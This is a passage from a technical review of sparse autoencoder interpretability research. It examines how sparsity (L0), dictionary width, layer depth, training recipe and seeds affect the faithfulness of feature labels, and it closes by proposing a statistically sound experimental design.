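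At most $n$ directions can be linearly independent in a space of $n$ dimensions, so the guarantee requires $K \le n/2$. That limit is 1,152 for Gemma-2-2B and 384 for Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions. The highest L0 target in *SAEBench* exceeds the limit for Pythia, but most public SAEs are far below it. The limit is approximate for most SAEs because they don't allow negative activations, which rules out some of the alternatives.

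However, the theory assumes perfect reconstruction. An SAE that leaves part of the activation unexplained can have many nearly equivalent solutions at a much lower $K$, so the limit doesn't show that an L0 of 100 or 200 is safe.

### From artificial data to language models

Artificial data of this kind has one correct $K$ because every sample uses the same number of features, but text probably doesn't have a single correct value. The end of a predictable phrase may involve fewer concepts than a word that resolves an ambiguity, so an L0 that is right on average could be too low for some tokens and too high for others. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs can vary the number of active features from token to token, but standard TopK SAEs can't.

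The simplest test also chose each sample's true features at random, so it lacked the strong correlations that encourage merging. Song and colleagues made later versions more realistic by dividing the features into groups and drawing all of a sample's features from one group. Some groups were also much more common than others.

Setting $K$ correctly doesn't ensure good features if the SAE's width is wrong. With eight true features active per sample and $K = 8$, recovery was 0.95 when the SAE had 160 features for 80 true ones, but 0.75 when it had 80 features for 800 true ones. SAEs for language models may well be closer to the second case, since nobody knows how many concepts a model represents.

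Because the true features of language models aren't known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to test their method on them indirectly. The L0 they selected with their proxy metric coincided with the best performance on sparse probing. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

This is encouraging, but sparse probing is an imprecise guide. *SAEBench* reports that sparse-probing scores fell within a narrow range and did little to distinguish between sparsities. Earlier results from the same project showed that the best L0 for sparse probing varied considerably between layers of Gemma-2-2B. If that reflects the correct L0, SAE suites with the same target L0 at every layer will have the wrong L0 at some layers. The best L0 may also depend on the training method, since ReLU SAEs with 65K features and an L0 above 200 had the highest sparse-probing scores.

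A feature that detects a concept well can still have effects that its label doesn't predict, as the toy "legal language" feature did. The evidence that a low L0 harms features is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms their labels. The clearest sign in a language model that merging affects behaviour is that RAVEL scores are better at a high L0, though better reconstruction could explain part of that.

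For the same reason, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's conclusion doesn't directly contradict the *SAEBench* recommendation of an L0 of 50 to 150. Raising L0 could bring the features closer to the model's own concepts while making each one harder for a judge to recognise. *SAEBench* bases its recommended range on both, along with six other scores.

When Puri and colleagues compared two dictionary widths, the wider dictionary also had the higher L0. The results in *SAEBench* suggest that the wider dictionary's labels would score somewhat worse even if width had no effect.

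### Deeper layers may need more active features

The clearest evidence that the right L0 depends on depth comes from diffusion language models, which start with masked text and fill in the tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 16K features on two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, at six layers of each, with six L0 settings per layer.

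Variance explained rose steadily with L0 at every depth. In LLaDA-8B, shallow and middle layers reached high variance explained at moderate L0s, while deeper layers typically needed a higher L0 to match them. Very sparse SAEs tended to change the model's loss more in deeper layers. The results for Dream-7B were similar.

In shallow layers, inserting a very sparse SAE sometimes *reduced* the loss, possibly because the SAE removed information that was unhelpful for filling in masked tokens. A faithful reconstruction would leave the model's predictions unchanged, including its mistakes, so the lower loss isn't evidence of fidelity. The change looks like an improvement when measured by loss, but it would increase the KL divergence from the original model.

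Wang, Jiang and colleagues ran the same sweep on an ordinary language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, where inserting an SAE generally raised the loss. Their conclusions about depth concern the diffusion models, though, and results for other ordinary models point in different directions:

- In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that SAEs with similar L0s left far more of the variance unexplained at late layers than at the first. This matches the diffusion results, since it suggests that late layers need more active features for the same reconstruction quality.
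- In Llama-3-8B, the early layers suffered most when Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limited every SAE to 64 features per token. But imposing such a limit after training may do more harm than training an SAE to use 64 features from the start.

The two studies also used different measures, which can give conflicting results about depth even within one model. Settling the question would require training SAEs at several L0s on every layer of an ordinary model and reporting both variance explained and KL divergence for each.

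*DLM-Scope* also includes a steering test that comes closer to measuring label faithfulness. Wang, Jiang and colleagues had each model continue neutral openings such as "Findings show that", with and without steering, and scored how much more strongly the feature's concept appeared in the steered text. They used SAEs with an L0 of 80. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the average gain rose from 0.16 at layer 1 to 0.28 at layer 23, then fell to 0.03 at layer 27, the deepest layer tested.

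An L0 too low for such a deep layer is unlikely to fully explain the fall at layer 27. At the same layer and L0, the two types of SAE for Dream-7B scored 0.29 and 0.33, even though Dream is a diffusion model, the kind whose deep layers clearly needed more active features. The comparison isn't exact, because steering acts on Dream at each of 30 steps and so has repeated chances to take effect.

### Labels for rare and frequent features

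Features in the same SAE can fire at very different rates. In a TopK SAE that Song and colleagues trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, some features fired less than once per million tokens and others on more than a tenth of all tokens.

*SAEBench* states that features that fire very often tend to be less interpretable, but gives no measurement to support this. *Llama Scope* and *Gemma Scope 2* both tried to limit the number of such features.

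One possible reason is that a frequent feature needs a broad label, which is hard to get right. In an example from Wang, Jiang and colleagues, a language model described one feature of a diffusion model as responding to the lowercase letter "e". Almost any English passage contains an "e", so this label is little help in predicting when the feature fires. A judge using it predicted that all 14 test passages would activate the feature, but only four did, for an accuracy of 29%. For a feature labeled as responding to the Internet of Things, the judge was right on 13 of the 14.

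The test itself also treats frequent and rare features differently. If a feature fires on a share $p$ of tokens, independently at each one, the chance that it fires at least once in a random passage of 128 tokens is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{128}$$

If a feature fired independently on each token, the chance that a random passage activates it would be about 12% at a firing rate of 0.1% and 72% at a firing rate of 1%. Real activations cluster together, so the true figures are lower. Even so, nearly all the random passages are clear negatives for a rare feature, while many of them activate a frequent one and the judge has to spot a few exceptions. A difference in scores between the two features could therefore arise because the test is harder for one than the other.

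At the other extreme, the rarest features often get no score. Wang, Jiang and colleagues skipped those with fewer than 15 estimated activations in 5 million tokens, or three per million. In the Pythia-160M SAE, only about 1% of features fire that rarely. The filter in the sensitivity study was much stricter and excluded half to four-fifths of each dictionary. Average label scores can therefore describe mainly the features that fire more often.

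Rare features are also less stable. Song and colleagues trained the Pythia SAE more than once and compared the directions of matched features:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

Labels seem to follow the same pattern. When two matched features had a similarity above 0.58, a language model rated the agreement between their labels 8.3 out of 10 on average. For pairs with a similarity between 0.34 and 0.58, the average was 4.1. A label for one of the rarest features is therefore less likely to describe something that another training run would also find.

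An experiment on artificial data suggests a reason. It trained an SAE with only 80 features on data containing ten groups of 80 true features each, with the most common group appearing ten times as often as the rarest. The number of SAE features per group grew faster than the group's frequency, roughly as the frequency to the power of 1.34. On the fitted curve, the most common group gets about 36 of the 80 features and the rarest gets fewer than two. An SAE feature for a rare group then has to represent dozens of true features, and which ones it covers can vary from run to run.

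This evidence is indirect, because a stable feature can have a label that is wrong about its effects in every run. The frequent features with the highest similarity are also the kind that researchers consider hard to interpret. A direct test would group the features of one SAE by firing rate and apply FADE's steering test to each group.

### Firing rate and causal effect

A feature's average effect on the model is its firing rate multiplied by its average effect when it fires. If a feature fires on 5% of tokens and ablating it raises the loss by 0.001 on each of them, its average effect over all text is 0.00005. If another feature fires on one token in 100,000 and ablating it raises the loss there by 1, its average effect is only 0.00001, although its effect when it fires is a thousand times larger.

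Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one raised the average loss, which favours features that fire often. Explaining a single output requires measuring each feature's effect on that output, where a rare feature could be decisive.

Features that fire about equally often can have very different effects when removed. In the ablations by Hoang and colleagues, removing the selected features often reduced accuracy far more than removing control features with similar firing rates. But the experiment didn't vary firing rate, so rare and frequent features could still differ in their typical effects.

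Comparing how often a feature fires on two kinds of text may be more useful than measuring its overall firing rate. The unlearning test in *SAEBench* uses this comparison to find features linked to hazardous biology. It discards features that fire too often on Wikipedia text, keeps those that fire most often on biology papers, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. A feature that fires equally often on both would be a poor choice, even if its overall rate matched that of a selected feature.

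## Separating width, sparsity and depth from the training recipe

Width, L0 and layer are hard to study separately because holding one fixed often changes something else. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs with 46,080 features at three depths of GPT-2 Small, using a range of L1 penalties. The table compares three of these SAEs whose L0 came out nearly equal.

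| Reading point | L1 coefficient | L0 | Features that still fire | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 2 | 0.8 | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| Before layer 6 | 4 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| Before layer 10 | 10 | 74.9 | 28,000 | 0.202 |

The rise in loss differs by a factor of more than 12. The SAEs have the same nominal width, but many more features died at the two later layers, which left smaller working dictionaries there. If labels scored worse before layer 10 than before layer 2, the cause could be depth, the smaller working dictionary or the larger part of the computation that the SAE misses.

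The same penalty coefficient can produce very different sparsities at different layers. With a coefficient of 4, L0 was 18 before layer 2 and 69 before layer 6. With a coefficient of 6, it was 43 before layer 6 and 163 before layer 10. The res-jb SAEs also share one coefficient, so comparing their layers probably means comparing very different sparsities.

TopK SAEs have the same L0 at every layer by construction, but the share of variance they leave unexplained still differs between layers. Wang and colleagues tested the *Qwen-Scope* SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B on logic questions and found that this share was 0.07 to 0.18 at layers 2 to 7 and 0.01 to 0.03 at layers 20 to 24. Massive activations may distort these figures, since they make variance explained especially unreliable in this suite.

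Comparisons between suites add more differences. In the single-token study, Cho, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that training data, dictionary width, training recipe and conversion after training all vary together across suites. The language model and its tokenizer vary too. The evaluation can also treat suites unequally. For example, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal applied one TopK rule to every SAE, including those that have a different rule.

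### Changing one setting at a time

Wang and colleagues tested whether their chain-of-thought results depended on the choice of SAE. Their measure, $\Delta p$, is the fall in an answer's probability when they remove the features shared by direct and reasoned answers. For Gemma-2-2B, they started from SAEs with 16K features and an L0 of 105, then changed one setting at a time, either widening the dictionary or lowering L0. The table gives the average $\Delta p$ across layers.

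| Questions | 16K, L0 of 105 | 65K, L0 of 105 | 16K, L0 of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.206 | 0.198 | 0.191 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.307 | 0.283 | 0.281 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.509 | 0.490 | 0.479 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.129 |

Both changes lowered $\Delta p$ by 4% to 8% on all four sets of questions. In Gemma-2-9B, widening the dictionary from 16K to 131K lowered it by 7% to 13%, and reducing L0 from 129 to 50 lowered it by 3% to 7%.

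In Qwen3-1.7B, however, $\Delta p$ rose by up to 3% when L0 fell from 100 to 50. (The paper's table gives the starting L0 as 129, but the text gives 100, which matches the published suite.) Lowering L0 had a small effect in each model, but not always in the same direction.

Across the Gemma-2-2B comparisons, a question's $\Delta p$ with the original SAE correlated strongly with its $\Delta p$ with an altered one (0.80 to 0.91). $\Delta p$ also varied across layers in a similar way, although the original SAEs gave slightly higher values at layers 15 to 20. Wang and colleagues conclude that $\Delta p$ reflects the model's reasoning more than the peculiarities of an SAE.

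Part of this agreement may come from differences in the model's confidence across questions. $\Delta p$ can't exceed the answer's original probability, so a question that the model answers with a probability of 0.3 must score low with every SAE, while one answered with a probability of 0.95 can score much higher. This could produce a high correlation even between SAEs that identify different features as important. Dividing each $\Delta p$ by the original probability would reduce this effect.

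Wang and colleagues also compared L0 with $\Delta p$ across the layers of the Gemma models and found little correlation. But at each layer they had chosen an SAE with an L0 close to that of the first layer's SAE. With so little variation in L0, the correlation could be weak even if L0 had a large effect.

The design also leaves out a 65K SAE with an L0 of 46, which researchers would need to measure the *interaction* between width and sparsity. If $y(M, L)$ is the score of an SAE with width $M$ and L0 $L$, the interaction is

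$$I = \big[y(65\text{K}, 46) - y(65\text{K}, 105)\big] - \big[y(16\text{K}, 46) - y(16\text{K}, 105)\big]$$

If $I$ is zero, lowering L0 has the same effect at both widths. The effects may differ, though, because the missing SAE would have an average firing rate of only 0.07%, compared with 0.64% for the original. Its features might be too rare to label or train well, even if either change alone did little harm.

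The Qwen3-1.7B suite of He, Wang and colleagues includes a residual-stream SAE for every combination of 28 layers, two widths and two L0 targets, or 112 in total. However, the published comparison measures variance explained and the change in the model's loss. Neither it nor the $\Delta p$ experiment tests label faithfulness.

### Sparsity can have opposite effects in different designs

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) uses SAEs of increasing width to estimate how many dimensions of a layer's activations matter causally. Its estimate for the residual stream is 77% to 86% of the dimensions.

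*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* also tests sparsity on 20 SAEs of four designs. The preregistered criterion was a rank correlation above 0.70, but the result was 0.24. The correlation was negative within three of the designs (−0.70 to −0.10) and 0.74 among TopK SAEs, so the overall figure would be a poor guide to any one design. The paper attributes the TopK result to the TopK rule, which ties a feature's chance of firing to the number of active features.

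Cho, Wu and colleagues also found a difference between designs when they varied L0 at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. All the SAEs had about 18,000 features. The table shows the average drop in a token's logit after ablating the feature for that token.

| Design | L0 | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 25 | 0.152 |
| TopK | 50 | 0.094 |
| TopK | 75 | 0.060 |
| TopK | 100 | 0.036 |
| JumpReLU | 14 | 0.041 |
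| JumpReLU | 26 | 0.039 |
| JumpReLU | 95 | 0.043 |

In the TopK SAEs, the drop multiplied by $K$ is always between 3.6 and 4.7, as expected if a roughly fixed effect were divided among the active features. The JumpReLU SAEs don't fit this explanation, because their drop hardly changed while L0 increased almost sevenfold. Cho, Wu and colleagues suggest that TopK features compete for a limited number of places, whereas changing a JumpReLU threshold creates no such competition.

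For labels, the practical problem is that "a lower L0 gives features larger effects" could be true of one design and false of another.

### Differences between SAE families

An SAE *family*, such as *Gemma Scope* or *Llama Scope*, is a group of SAEs that share a training method. Cho, Wu and colleagues argue that the family affects how much a model depends on a single feature. They ablated a single-token feature and used the logit lens to read token scores directly from the altered activation. They counted the token as recovered if its rank was at most twice its rank before the ablation. A high recovery rate suggests that other features in the same activation carry the same information.

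The table also gives the median drop in the token's logit at the model's output.

| Model | SAE family | Recovery | Median drop in final logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 98% | 0.374 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 96% | 0.003 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 71% | 0.002 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 62% | 0.006 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 91% | 0.003 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 68% | 0.005 |
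| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 68% | 0.027 |

Recovery rates for *Llama Scope* seem to differ from those for most of the others. But no model in the study has SAEs from both *Llama Scope* and *Gemma Scope*, so the gap could come from the models. One possible cause is that the Gemma models, unlike Llama-3.1-8B, score each output token with the same vector that represents it as input. Removing a direction close to that vector would then lower the token's score more directly, whichever SAE the direction comes from.

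Features that look redundant at the layer of the edit can still affect the output. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest recovery rate but also the largest median drop at the final logits, about 120 times that of DeepSeek-R1-8B, although both use SAEs from the same family.

Tests within one model are more informative. Cho, Wu and colleagues found 627 cases in which a *Gemma Scope* SAE and a BatchTopK SAE had a feature for the same token at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-3-1B. Recovery was almost equal, at 66% and 68%. The BatchTopK features damaged the token's rank more, and ablating them disrupted later layers nearly twice as much. However, the BatchTopK SAEs also had twice as many features, so the training recipe wasn't the only difference.

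A comparison at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B kept the width the same and changed only the activation function. On 142 matched tokens, JumpReLU features lowered the token's rank by an average of 311 places, compared with 200 for TopK features. Since the larger comparison had found the opposite, Cho, Wu and colleagues conclude that the activation function alone can't explain the differences between the families.

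Another comparison at the same layer used two JumpReLU SAEs of similar width, one from *Gemma Scope* and one from the research community. Ablating a feature typically made the token's rank about 1.4 times worse in the *Gemma Scope* SAE and 4.2 times worse in the other. The comparison shows that changing the training recipe can matter, but not which part of the recipe is responsible, because the two SAEs differ in how they constrain the length of feature directions, among other things.

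The size of the difference also depends on the kind of token. Cho, Wu and colleagues counted two SAEs as agreeing if ablating their matched features disrupted about the same number of later layers. In Gemma-2-2B, *Gemma Scope* and BatchTopK agreed on 93% of the matched features for code and mathematics, but only 29% of those for function words such as "the".

One token they place in the function-word group, "al" as in "et al.", shows that a feature's label and effect can both depend on the SAE. Both SAEs have a feature aligned with this token at layer 22. Removing it lowered the token's score by 0.38 in the *Gemma Scope* SAE and by 2.72 in the BatchTopK SAE, which reduces the token's odds by 32% and 93%, respectively. Neuronpedia labels the first feature "the word et" and the second "et al. citation abbreviation".

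### Random seeds and training text

The random values an SAE starts training from, set by the *seed*, can change which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025) drew attention to this by comparing SAEs trained on the same data. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *FaithfulSAE* to study the effect of the training text. They matched features one-to-one between two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7.

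They tested whether SAEs learn more consistent features from text that the language model wrote itself. "Faithful" in the title refers to this text, not to the accuracy of labels. They suspected that unfamiliar text may produce features that reflect the text more than the model. For comparison, they used web text and *instruction data*, which consists of requests and responses.

In Pythia-2.8B, two SAEs trained on text the model generated shared 29% of their features, compared with 13% to 22% for three instruction datasets. In Pythia-1.4B, the SAEs trained on the model's text shared about 71%, the same as for two of the three instruction datasets.

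Web text usually did slightly better still:

| Model | The Pile (web and other text) | FineWeb (web text) | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 54% | 52% | 53% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemma 2B | 39% | 42% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22% | 22% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 9% | 9% |

These differences between datasets are much smaller than the differences between models. The larger models share far fewer features, but they also differ in $K$, dictionary width and learning rate, so model size may not be the cause.

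SAEs trained on the model's own text did better on other measures. They did best in 12 of 18 classification comparisons, and in five of seven models they had fewer features that fired frequently on random strings of tokens. A dataset can therefore be better by one measure and worse by another. Cho, Oh and colleagues did not test whether training on the model's own text improved the labels of individual features.

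Braun and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs for GPT-2 Small were fairly robust to a change of seed, which seems to conflict with Cho, Oh and colleagues' finding that SAEs trained with different seeds share only about half their features. But the studies used different methods. Braun and colleagues compared each feature with its closest counterpart and let several features match the same one. Cho, Oh and colleagues required one-to-one matches above a fixed cut-off, and their SAEs used TopK instead of an L1 penalty.

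Variation between training seeds provides a baseline for comparing settings. If two widths differ in label faithfulness by 0.02, and retraining the same SAE with a new seed also changes the score by about 0.02, the difference may not be due to width.

### Training an SAE on the model's output

The training objective itself can change the relationship between L0 and fidelity. Braun and colleagues trained *end-to-end* SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's next-token probabilities instead of the activation. During training, the reconstruction passes through the rest of the model, whose parameters stay fixed, and the loss is

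$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}} + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, end-to-end SAEs raised the model's loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs with the same L0. An ordinary SAE needed 69 active features to match an end-to-end SAE with 28. Doubling the ordinary SAE's training data or making it two-thirds wider didn't noticeably narrow the gap. Changing the training objective can therefore have a larger effect than a sizeable change in width.

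An SAE can preserve a model's output while changing how the model reaches it. The end-to-end SAEs produced activations in later layers that were much further from the originals, and they learned quite different features from different seeds. To limit this, Braun and colleagues trained another version that also had to reproduce the activations of later layers. It kept most of the gain in fidelity, learned similar features from different seeds and needed 37 active features for a slightly smaller rise in loss.

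Whether the second version's labels score better than those of ordinary SAEs depends on what is held equal. Braun and colleagues tested how well labels for about 200 features per SAE predicted activations. The scores did not differ between the two types at a similar L0. At a similar rise in loss, the second version's labels scored better at layers 2 and 6, but not at layer 10.

Both results can be true. At equal fidelity, the ordinary SAE has more active features (a higher L0), and automated label scores tend to fall as L0 rises. The new objective may therefore improve label scores only by allowing a sparser code. A researcher who reported only one comparison could conclude that the recipe matters for labels or that it doesn't, depending on which comparison they reported. Neither comparison tested the labels against the model's output.

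### Random baselines

A score can also vary with width or L0 for reasons unrelated to what the SAE has learned. Heap and colleagues (2025) reported that SAEs can find interpretable features even in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. These features can still follow patterns in the input text, since different words produce different activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ask more broadly whether SAEs beat random baselines.

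Causal scores may have a similar weakness. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* compared the roles of the encoder and decoder in a score based on attribution patching, a fast estimate of the effect of ablation. It concludes that the score reflects when features fire and how their directions feed into later layers, not whether the SAE has recovered causal concepts.

A random baseline can help show whether width and sparsity affect faithfulness if researchers build one for every combination of width and L0. Suppose label scores for trained features fall from 0.20 to 0.15 as dictionaries widen, while scores for random directions with the same firing rates fall from 0.08 to 0.03. Trained features would score 0.12 higher than random directions at both widths, so the decline would probably come from the test or from the firing rates.

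A tie between trained and random features would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that training had found nothing useful or that the test was so easy that bad features passed too. A random direction is also an imperfect baseline, because ablating it can remove part of several real concepts. A causal test with known answers, such as one using the reference dictionary of Makelov and colleagues, would help distinguish these possibilities.

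### Counting dictionaries, not features

Studies of SAEs often measure thousands of features but only a few dictionaries. For a claim about width, L0 or layer, the sample size is the number of dictionaries, because all the features in a dictionary share the same settings and training run. Measuring more features from one dictionary makes its average more precise but adds no evidence about how that average would change at another width.

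Suppose researchers train $D$ dictionaries with the same settings and score $m$ features from each. If $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation between dictionaries and $\sigma_F$ is the standard deviation between features in the same dictionary, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_F^2}{D\,m}$$

Scoring more features shrinks only the second term. With $\sigma_D = 0.03$, $\sigma_F = 0.25$ and 1,000 features from one dictionary, the standard error is 0.031. Treating the features as independent evidence about the settings would give a standard error of 0.008, about a quarter of the correct value. A difference of 0.02 between two such dictionaries would then look close to significant, even though it is less than half its actual standard error.

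FADE compares two widths using 1,000 features from each dictionary, but only one dictionary per width. Similarly, the $p$-value of 0.036 for the layer 1 comparison between TopK and JumpReLU comes from 142 tokens, so it is evidence more about those particular dictionaries than about the two activation functions.

With fewer dictionaries, a correlation must also be stronger to be statistically significant. The table gives the smallest Spearman correlation that reaches $p = 0.05$ in a two-sided test.

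| Dictionaries | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.36 |

The four TopK SAEs of Cho, Wu and colleagues are in perfect order, but four dictionaries would line up this way by chance, in one direction or the other, with a probability of 2/24, or 0.083, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Their reported $p$-value of 0.020 comes from a Pearson correlation, which assumes more about the data. Across the 704 individual features, the correlation with L0 was only 0.08, so $K$ is a poor predictor for any one feature. The lack of a trend among the JumpReLU SAEs is even weaker evidence, because there are only three of them.

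A finding of "no correlation" is often uninformative when a study compares only a few dictionaries. If eight dictionaries show a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.7. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study with eight dictionaries would detect it only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 30 dictionaries.

Across the 20 SAEs in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, the correlation is 0.24, with an interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.6. This is good evidence against the predicted 0.70 but does not rule out a moderate relationship. The correlations for each design are based on about five SAEs, so their signs are also uncertain.

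Correlations can be weak for other reasons too. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, loss recovered was close to its maximum across the L0s tested on three models, and a score that varies so little can't correlate strongly with label quality in a noisy test. A relationship that rises and then falls, like the one between steering gain and depth in Qwen-2.5-7B, can also produce a correlation near zero.

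Using many layers doesn't fully solve the problem. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so results from 42 layers of one model provide less evidence than 42 independent results would. Depth trends also differ between Gemma and Llama, so a trend found in one model may not hold in another.

### A test that could separate the settings

A sound test would train every combination of several widths, L0s and layers with the same data and objective, and repeat at least some combinations with new seeds. For each dictionary $d$, researchers could then fit the average label faithfulness as

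$$y_d = \alpha_{\text{layer}} + \beta \log M + \gamma \log L + \delta\,(\log M)(\log L) + \varepsilon_d$$

where $\alpha_{\text{layer}}$ is a separate constant for each layer, so the model doesn't assume a steady trend with depth. The coefficient $\delta$ measures whether the effect of width depends on sparsity. Further terms could let both effects differ between layers. Repeated seeds would show how much of $\varepsilon_d$ comes from training alone.

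Researchers would also need to decide whether to match dictionaries on fidelity. Comparing dictionaries with the same rise in loss shows whether width affects labels apart from its effect on reconstruction. But if a wider dictionary has better labels because it reconstructs more of the activation, matching would remove part of the benefit. Reporting results with and without matching would show both the overall effect of width and the effect apart from reconstruction.

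The scoring should include rare features and should test labels against the model's output. Features from wide and narrow dictionaries should also have the same chance of being included in the average, which FADE's cut-off for steering does not ensure.

*Gemma Scope 2* already provides much of the necessary material. Its grid of widths, L0 targets and depths would give 48 dictionaries for each of five models. Scoring 200 features from each dictionary would take 9,600 steering tests per model. That is as many as scoring 4,800 features from each of two dictionaries, but it would give far better evidence about the effects of width, sparsity and depth. The suite would still need dictionaries trained with additional seeds, and repeating the test with a second training recipe would show whether the results apply beyond *Gemma Scope 2*.
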